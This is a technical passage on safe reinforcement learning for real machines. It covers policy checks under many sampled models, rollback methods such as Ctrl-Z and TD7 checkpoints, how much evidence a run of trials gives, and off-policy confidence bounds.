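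Some constrained learning methods use Lyapunov functions to keep the expected cost within its limit throughout training. Mestres and colleagues note that finding these functions can take a lot of computation, and that the proofs of convergence cover only a limited class of problems.

### Testing each policy on many plausible models

When a learner is uncertain which model is correct, it can require a policy to be safe under many possible models. Suppose five models all fit the data so far and predict safety costs of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 13 for a new policy. If the limit is 6, the mean prediction of 5 is within it, but the fifth model's prediction is not. If the fifth model is correct, a learner that checks only the mean would accept an unsafe policy.

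Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a method on this idea called SBSRL. Each round works as follows:

1. The learner updates its estimate of the system's dynamics and of how uncertain that estimate is.
2. It takes a set of models drawn at random and adjusts any that no longer fit the data.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted return whose cost stays below a slightly tightened limit under every model.
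4. It also requires the policy to visit situations where the dynamics are still uncertain. If no safe policy would provide enough new information, exploration ends.
5. It runs the policy for one episode and adds the data.

On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, this method stayed within the cost limit throughout training. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit on both tasks.

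The researchers also tested a version with neural networks on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind a stack of tyres. The safety limit applied to the energy lost in collisions. After training on recorded drives, the car improved its reward over three runs and stayed within the limit. A version that used only the average energy-loss estimate lost more energy in collisions.

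The formal guarantee covers a version that uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method for estimating unknown functions, rather than the networks used on the car. It assumes that the real dynamics differ from the starting model by no more than a known amount, and that at least one policy is safe under every model within that range. If the real system lies outside the range, all the sampled models may be wrong in the same way, and a policy can pass every check and still be unsafe.

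Even when these assumptions hold, the guarantee can be too strict to use. It tightens the cost limit by

$$\zeta\,\sqrt{n}\;\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma}$$

where $\zeta$ is the error of the best sampled model, $n$ is the number of state variables, $T$ is the number of steps, $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step, and $\sigma$ is the size of the system's random noise. With four variables, 100 steps, a highest cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, an error of just 0.001 tightens the limit by 200. An episode can't cost more than 100, so no policy could pass. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer sampled models than the theory demands were enough in practice, so confidence in the method rests mostly on its experiments. The guarantee also limits only the expected cost, so a single episode may still end in a crash.

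### Undoing a harmful step

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, let the learner take back a step that turns out much worse than expected. They tested this on two toy tasks with small grids. In one, the learner walks along a cliff, and falls dropped from 2.2 per episode to 0.004. In the other, a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger, and illegal pick-ups and drop-offs fell from 110 per episode to 0.07.

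Most of this gain probably comes from undoing mistakes. The taxi learner undid about 111 steps per episode, almost exactly the number of illegal actions the ordinary learner took. When the researchers removed the undo step and kept only a penalty for actions that are hard to reverse, results were slightly worse than with ordinary learning.

The simulator undoes a step by returning the learner to its previous state. A real robot can sometimes drive back to where it was, but it can't undo spilling water or breaking its gripper, so the safety check for such actions has to come before the step.

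## Testing each new policy and returning to an earlier one

Update limits, better critics and safety filters make a bad policy less likely but don't rule one out. *For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often TD3 got worse late in runs of five million steps. After an evaluation, there was about a 30% chance that at least one of the next ten would be 50% worse. Those ten evaluations span 50,000 steps, or about 42 minutes on a robot that makes 20 decisions per second. Anyone who trains on a real machine therefore needs a way to detect a bad policy quickly and an earlier good policy to return to.

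### Warning signs

The average return is often slow to show a problem. Several other measurements can change earlier, and most take no extra work to record.

| Warning sign | Likely fault | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The worst episodes get worse while the average holds | The policy now fails in some situations | Save a checkpoint and run more tests from those situations |
| The KL divergence between successive policies jumps | Updates are too large | Stop training on the current batch and lower the learning rate |
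| The critic's predictions rise but the returns don't | The critic overrates some actions | Pause policy updates and train the critic on fresh data |
| Feature rank falls | The network may be losing plasticity | Test a copy of the network on new targets |
| The safety filter or a person intervenes more often | The policy is drifting towards a limit, or the machine has changed | Put the last tested policy back in control and see whether it still works |

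None of these quantities has a universal safe value, so the alarm levels have to come from the run's own history. Interventions need particular attention because if a filter corrects more and more bad actions, the return may stay the same while the policy gets worse.

Behaviour can also change before reward falls. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language-model agents, describes runs in which the number of turns per episode changed about fifteen training steps before the reward collapsed. It recommends saving a checkpoint as soon as that number exceeds about 1.5 times its usual level. On a robot, episode length or motor effort might give a similar warning, but probably not fifteen steps ahead. Regular checkpoints are still necessary because a policy saved when the warning appears may already be damaged.

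Jumps in the critic's values can be a similar warning sign. In Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues' experiments with a simulated ant, large dips in reward coincided with such jumps.

*Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (Zhang, Su and Li, 2026) makes the response automatic. Its version of PPO tracks the variance of the critic's prediction errors. When the variance is below its moving average, a trust score rises slightly. Otherwise the score falls by more, and a low score can reduce the learning rate. The paper reports higher returns and fewer late failures than other robust methods when rewards were corrupted.

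This rule could slow down a healthy run. If the variance fluctuates around a constant level, it will be above its average in roughly half the rounds. Each fall in trust is larger than each rise, so trust can drift towards zero even when nothing is wrong. Lowering trust only when the variance exceeds its average by a clear margin would make this less likely.

### Measuring the reliability of a run

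Two runs can reach the same average return even if one improves smoothly and the other collapses repeatedly. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed seven measures for distinguishing such runs. Three measure spread with the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The other four use the conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes.

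| Measure | What it describes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over time | Ordinary swings during training, with the trend removed | One run |
| Short-term risk | The worst drops from one evaluation to the next | One run |
| Long-term risk | The worst falls below the best result so far | One run |
| Spread across runs | How much repeated runs differ | Several runs |
| Risk across runs | The final performance of the worst runs | Several runs |
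| Spread across episodes | How much a fixed policy's returns vary | One policy |
| Risk across episodes | A fixed policy's worst returns | One policy |

Short-term and long-term risk within a run measure different problems. If successive evaluations give 100, 97, 94, 91 and 88, no single drop exceeds 3, but the return ends up 12 below its peak. Long-term risk would reflect this decline much more than short-term risk. Long-term risk also depends on how often the team evaluates, so runs are comparable only if they use the same evaluation schedule.

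Chan and colleagues ran five algorithms 30 times each on a set of simulated robot tasks. SAC and TD3 had similar median performance, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. Both did relatively poorly on the two measures for fixed policies. A team choosing an algorithm for a real machine can first run this comparison in a simulator, ideally on its own task, because the rankings varied somewhat between tasks. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) builds on these measures.

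### Ctrl-Z: undoing harmful updates

Ctrl-Z, the method that Dasagi and colleagues propose, allows updates of any size and reverses them if performance drops far enough. It repeats the following cycle:

1. The learner trains for 30 episodes.
2. It stops updating and runs the current policy for 20 evaluation episodes.
3. It compares the 20 returns with the stored returns of every earlier checkpoint.
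4. If the current policy does badly enough against any checkpoint, the learner goes back to the parameters of the checkpoint that beat it by the widest margin.

The comparison uses the statistic from the Mann–Whitney test:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big(R^{(i)}_{\text{current}}>R^{(j)}_{\text{earlier}}\big)$$

With $M=20$ episodes per policy, there are 400 pairs of returns, and $\rho$ is the share in which the current policy's return is higher. If the two policies are equally good, $\rho$ is about 0.5. The learner goes back to the earlier policy if $\rho$ is below 0.1, or fewer than 40 of the 400 pairs.

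Counting pairs keeps one extreme return from dominating the result. It also works when returns don't follow a normal distribution, and the researchers' plots showed that a hopping robot's returns often didn't. To choose the threshold, they trained REINFORCE to balance a pole on a cart, with 50 runs for each value. Thresholds between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the highest rewards.

They then added Ctrl-Z to DDPG and TD3 on six simulated tasks: five with robots that walk, run or hop, and one with an arm that reaches for a target. Each run lasted a million steps, including those in the evaluation episodes.

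When DDPG ran at twice its recommended learning rate, Ctrl-Z quickly restored performance after each drop. With the randomly altered settings, Ctrl-Z improved DDPG on five of the six tasks. It made no significant difference to TD3, probably because TD3 had fewer bad updates to undo.

Evaluation takes up 40% of the episodes. An off-policy learner can still train on this data, and Dasagi and colleagues added it to the replay buffer, with extra updates to make up for the pause. On a real machine, running bad policies is a bigger problem than the time spent on evaluation. If a policy goes wrong just after one evaluation, it can run for up to 50 episodes before the learner returns to an earlier policy. In that time, a walking robot that falls in every episode and takes two minutes to reset would fall 50 times and spend 100 minutes being reset.

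### What a threshold of 0.1 detects

Suppose the returns of both policies follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and the mean has fallen by $d$. Then the expected value of the statistic is

$$\rho=\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting $\rho$ to 0.1 gives $d\approx1.8\sigma$. If a robot's returns average 3,000 with a standard deviation of 100, the threshold corresponds to a fall of about 180. With a standard deviation of 800, it corresponds to a fall of about 1,450, almost half the return.

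The test usually misses smaller declines. A fall of one standard deviation has an expected $\rho$ of 0.24, and with 20 episodes per policy, comparing the new policy with any one checkpoint would trigger a return to an earlier policy only about 1 or 2% of the time. In exchange, an unchanged policy would fall below the threshold and cause a false alarm in fewer than one comparison in 10,000.

The threshold is therefore much stricter than a 10% significance level. A conventional one-sided test at 5% would reject the new policy at a $\rho$ of about 0.35. But Ctrl-Z compares each policy with the whole history of checkpoints, so a more sensitive threshold would cause more false alarms as the history grew.

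This statistic is even less sensitive to occasional failures. Suppose a new policy fails completely in half its episodes and performs exactly as before in the rest. The failed episodes lose every comparison, and the others win half of theirs, so $\rho$ is 0.25 and the policy passes. The policy would have to fail in more than 80% of its episodes for $\rho$ to drop below 0.1. Detecting that a robot has started to fall in half its runs therefore requires a separate limit on the number of falls.

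The formula also needs to change for tasks with a pass-or-fail reward. It counts only pairs in which the current return is strictly higher, so comparing two policies that always succeed would give a score of 0, and the learner would revert to the earlier policy for no reason. Counting each tie as half a win, a standard convention for this test, gives the correct value of 0.5.

### Requiring evidence of improvement

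Ctrl-Z keeps a new policy unless there is strong evidence that it is worse. *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates* (Tessler, Merlis and Mannor, 2019) instead requires evidence that a new policy is better. Its version of TD3 continues to train a candidate policy but holds the target networks fixed. Every 10,000 or 50,000 steps, depending on the task, it runs the candidate and the old target policy for 10 episodes each. The candidate replaces the old policy only if a statistical test gives 80–90% confidence that it is better.

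If the two policies' returns vary equally and the test requires 90% confidence, the candidate's average return must be about 0.6 standard deviations higher to pass. A smaller improvement, even if real, may not pass until further training increases it.

On the inverted-pendulum task, ordinary TD3 found policies with the highest possible score, then replaced them with much worse ones. The conservative version mostly kept the good policy. Across the tasks, it learned more slowly at first but later overtook ordinary TD3, and its performance fluctuated less over time.

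If a joint has worn, running the old policy again for every test keeps the comparison fair, because the wear affects both policies. Ctrl-Z relies on stored returns, so it would compare the new policy with returns from before the wear, and could keep going back to checkpoints that no longer perform as they did.

Repeating the test also corrects for luck. Suppose 50 checkpoints are equally good and each is tested on 20 episodes. The highest average will typically overstate that checkpoint's performance by about half the standard deviation of a single episode's return.

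*Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers choose a policy at the end of a run. The two common choices are the last policy and the one with the best periodic evaluation. With an on-policy algorithm on standard control tasks, both could be considerably worse than the best policy the run had produced. The paper recommends a separate validation stage within a fixed computing budget. On a robot, this could mean shortlisting a few checkpoints and giving each a fresh set of trials.

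### Keeping a tested policy for use

TD7, the algorithm in *For SALE*, uses checkpoints only to choose which policy to deploy. The learner tests each policy for up to 20 episodes, holding it fixed and postponing training until the test ends. The test stops as soon as an episode scores below the checkpoint's worst. If the policy's worst episode is better than the checkpoint's worst, the policy becomes the new checkpoint.

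Stopping a test at the first failure limits the damage from a bad policy. One that fails in half its episodes would run for two episodes on average, instead of the full 20 in Ctrl-Z's evaluation.

The first two columns of results give average returns after five million steps, with and without checkpoints. The last two give returns after 300,000 steps. By default, TD7 assesses each policy for only one episode during the first 750,000 steps. The last column gives returns when TD7 can assess each policy for up to 50 episodes from the start.

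| Task | Checkpoints | No checkpoints | One episode at first | Up to 50 at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 18,165 | 18,328 | 15,031 | 6,658 |
| Hopper | 4,075 | 3,851 | 2,948 | 2,668 |
| Walker2d | 7,397 | 6,519 | 5,379 | 2,897 |
| Ant | 10,133 | 10,388 | 6,171 | 3,709 |
| Humanoid | 10,281 | 9,521 | 5,332 | 2,060 |

Checkpoints made a clear difference only on Walker2d. On the other tasks, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Long tests early in training did much more harm, because the learner spent most of its time collecting data with outdated policies. Short tests and frequent updates are a better use of simulated time at that stage.

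TD7 never returns the learner to a checkpoint. If the current policy collapses, it continues to generate poor training data, so the stored checkpoint protects the deployed controller without breaking the feedback loop. A plant that has to keep producing could run the checkpoint most of the time and let the learner take control for short, supervised periods.

### How little twenty trials prove

A policy that completes 20 trials without failing may still fail often. If its true failure rate is $f$ and the trials are independent, it passes all $n$ of them with probability $(1-f)^n$. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is therefore

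$$f_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

The table assumes that each trial lasts 50 seconds and needs no reset.

| Trials without failure | Failure rate could be as high as | Machine time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 17 minutes |
| 59 | 5% | 49 minutes |
| 299 | 1% | 4.2 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 42 hours |

One failure in 20 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 14% to about 22%. Comparing two good policies takes far more trials. A conventional two-sided test needs about 435 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of telling a 95% success rate from a 90% one.

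Testing many policies weakens the evidence further. A policy that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of passing all 20 trials. If the learner produces ten such policies, there is a 73% chance that at least one of them passes. A policy that passes should then be tested in a second set of trials that were not used to select it.

The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which the policy will work. Twenty runs from the same starting position reveal little about how the policy performs from other positions. When failures are both rare and dangerous, it makes sense to test most situations in a simulator and use real trials mainly to check the simulator's predictions.

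### Testing a policy on stored data

A policy can sometimes fail a test before it has controlled the machine at all. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, estimate a new policy's return from episodes recorded under older ones. If the new policy would have been more likely to take the recorded actions, the episode gets more weight:

$$\hat R=R\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

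Their method chooses one candidate policy using a fifth of the recorded episodes and tests it on the rest. The test calculates a lower bound on the candidate's average return, usually at 95% confidence. If the bound is at least as high as a chosen baseline, such as the current policy's return, the method accepts the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found" and the current policy stays in control.

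The method keeps its test data separate because testing two candidates on the same data could double its chance of accepting at least one bad policy, and testing thousands would make the confidence level meaningless.

How much data is needed depends on how the method calculates the bound. On Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, a method using a bound with no assumptions about the distribution of returns needed 900 episodes to find an improvement. Restricting the search to policies close to the original reduced this to 400. With an approximate bound, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, the method could accept improvements after as few as 50. The methods wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time on Mountain Car, and never on the other two problems.

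The guarantee applies to each round separately. The original paper understated the risk over several rounds, and Thomas (2017) corrected it in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*. With an error rate of $\delta$ per round, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in $k$ rounds is at most $k\delta$. At 5% per round, this bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds. To keep the total risk over 20 rounds to at most 5%, each round needs a limit of 0.25%, which takes more data.

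Long episodes are harder to handle because the weights multiply at every step. Suppose a new policy shifts the mean of its only action by a tenth of a standard deviation in every state. One new episode is then worth about three recorded ones if episodes last 100 steps, and about 22,000 if they last 1,000. The method also requires the probability that the old policy would choose each recorded action, so it can't use recordings from a deterministic controller to test a different one. And if the machine has changed since the recordings, the guarantee no longer holds.

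Later methods use the same idea:

- *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) replaces a driving policy only when the new policy's lower bound on stored data exceeds the current policy's estimated performance.
- *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes an algorithm that departs from the old policy only in situations with enough data.

For a robot with long episodes, stored data is more useful for rejecting obviously bad policies than for proving that a policy is good. The team can feed recorded sensor readings to the new policy and look for actions that differ sharply from the old policy's, especially near a safety limit. Policies that pass can go on to simulated trials, and then to a few trials on the real robot with the safety filter active.

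### What to restore

A checkpoint of the policy alone is enough to restore a good controller, but if learning is to continue, the other parts of the learner matter too.

| Part | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Restore the last version that passed a test | It has a known record |
| Critic and target networks | Restore them with the policy, then train the critic first | The failed critic may still favour the actions that caused the fall |
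| Optimiser's averages | Restore them with the networks | They still reflect the updates that went wrong |
| Scaling of sensor readings | Restore it with the policy | The policy learned from inputs on that scale |
| Replay buffer | Keep it, but label the data from the failed policy | It contains failures that the critic can learn from |

This advice is based mainly on how the parts work, since there is little experimental evidence about which of them matter most. For example, Adam's average of the gradients is short and would soon recover by itself, but its average of the squared gradients is much longer, so a few very large gradients during a collapse could make the restored learner's updates too small for a long time.

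A failed policy may leave a robot off balance or moving too fast, in a state that the older policy has never encountered. Restoring the older policy's parameters doesn't correct that state, so a backup controller should bring the robot to a safe stop before the restored policy takes over.

### Going back without discarding newer data

When Larchenko went back to older policies in the LeHome garment-folding competition, he kept the data that newer ones had collected. He did this three times in the simulation round and once in the real-robot round, each time to free a stuck policy, so these restarts are weak evidence about recovery from a collapse.

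He thinks they succeeded because the older policy receives a large amount of varied data at once, whereas the newer policy developed alongside that data and settled into a habit. The final dataset for the simulation round held about 12,500 episodes. Older batches lost 2% of their weight per training round, down to a floor of 10%. His policy folded 79.6% of the garments correctly, 6.1 percentage points ahead of the next team, but that result reflects the whole system.

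He also avoided the newest checkpoint when he moved to a real robot, because a slightly older policy seemed a better starting point. The newest policies were the most specialised for the simulated task, but they had adapted too closely to the simulator's images. Shrinking the camera images in two steps instead of one lowered the success rate significantly, although the difference was almost invisible to the eye.

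Work on language models supports the idea that data can preserve what a learner has gained. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved the responses a model generated during reinforcement learning, then trained the original model to imitate them in the same order, without separating right answers from wrong ones. This closely reproduced the whole learning curve, and the responses from the last few steps were often enough to match the final model.

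If imitating the data reproduces the learning curve, then after a collapse, imitating the failed policy's data may reproduce the failure. A policy that learns by imitation should therefore not train on the failed policy's actions. An off-policy critic can still learn from them, because the data includes their poor rewards. PPO can't safely use them for ordinary updates, because they come from a policy very different from the restored one.

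Human takeovers can help separate useful data from harmful data. When Larchenko took control of a failing robot, he gave his corrections the most weight in later training. The weight of the policy's actions fell to zero over the five seconds before each takeover, so the policy wouldn't learn to repeat the moves that had caused the trouble.

### Avoiding the same failure again

A restored learner with the same settings and similar data may fail in the same way. Dasagi and colleagues acknowledge that Ctrl-Z doesn't use its evaluations to find out why performance fell.

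The first step is to run the restored policy for a few episodes. If it also performs worse than it used to, the cause is probably the machine, the sensors or the surroundings, and returning to an even earlier policy won't help. Larchenko lost days to a software update that skewed his robot's reported joint angles by about 10%.

If the restored policy still works, the next attempt needs different settings. *Long-MDR* (2026), a system for training language-model research agents, restores the policy and optimiser from the last checkpoint before the collapse, then continues training with a lower learning rate and a stronger bonus for varied behaviour. For a robot, a lower learning rate or a tighter limit on KL divergence is safer, because more varied actions can be more dangerous.

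Every later test should include the situations that caused the failure. A simulator makes this easy. Larchenko's software saved the simulator's state whenever the predicted chance of success dropped sharply during a promising attempt, and later attempts could start from that state. On real hardware, a team can recreate some of these situations by hand, for example by placing an object at an awkward angle, and test the dangerous ones only in the simulator.

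If the learner fails again, the checkpoint itself may be the problem. A network can lose plasticity while its return is still high, so the latest policy with a high return isn't always the best one to resume from. An earlier checkpoint, or a new network trained on the stored data, may work better. After two or three failed attempts on a real machine, it is usually less expensive to freeze the last tested policy and look for the cause in simulation.
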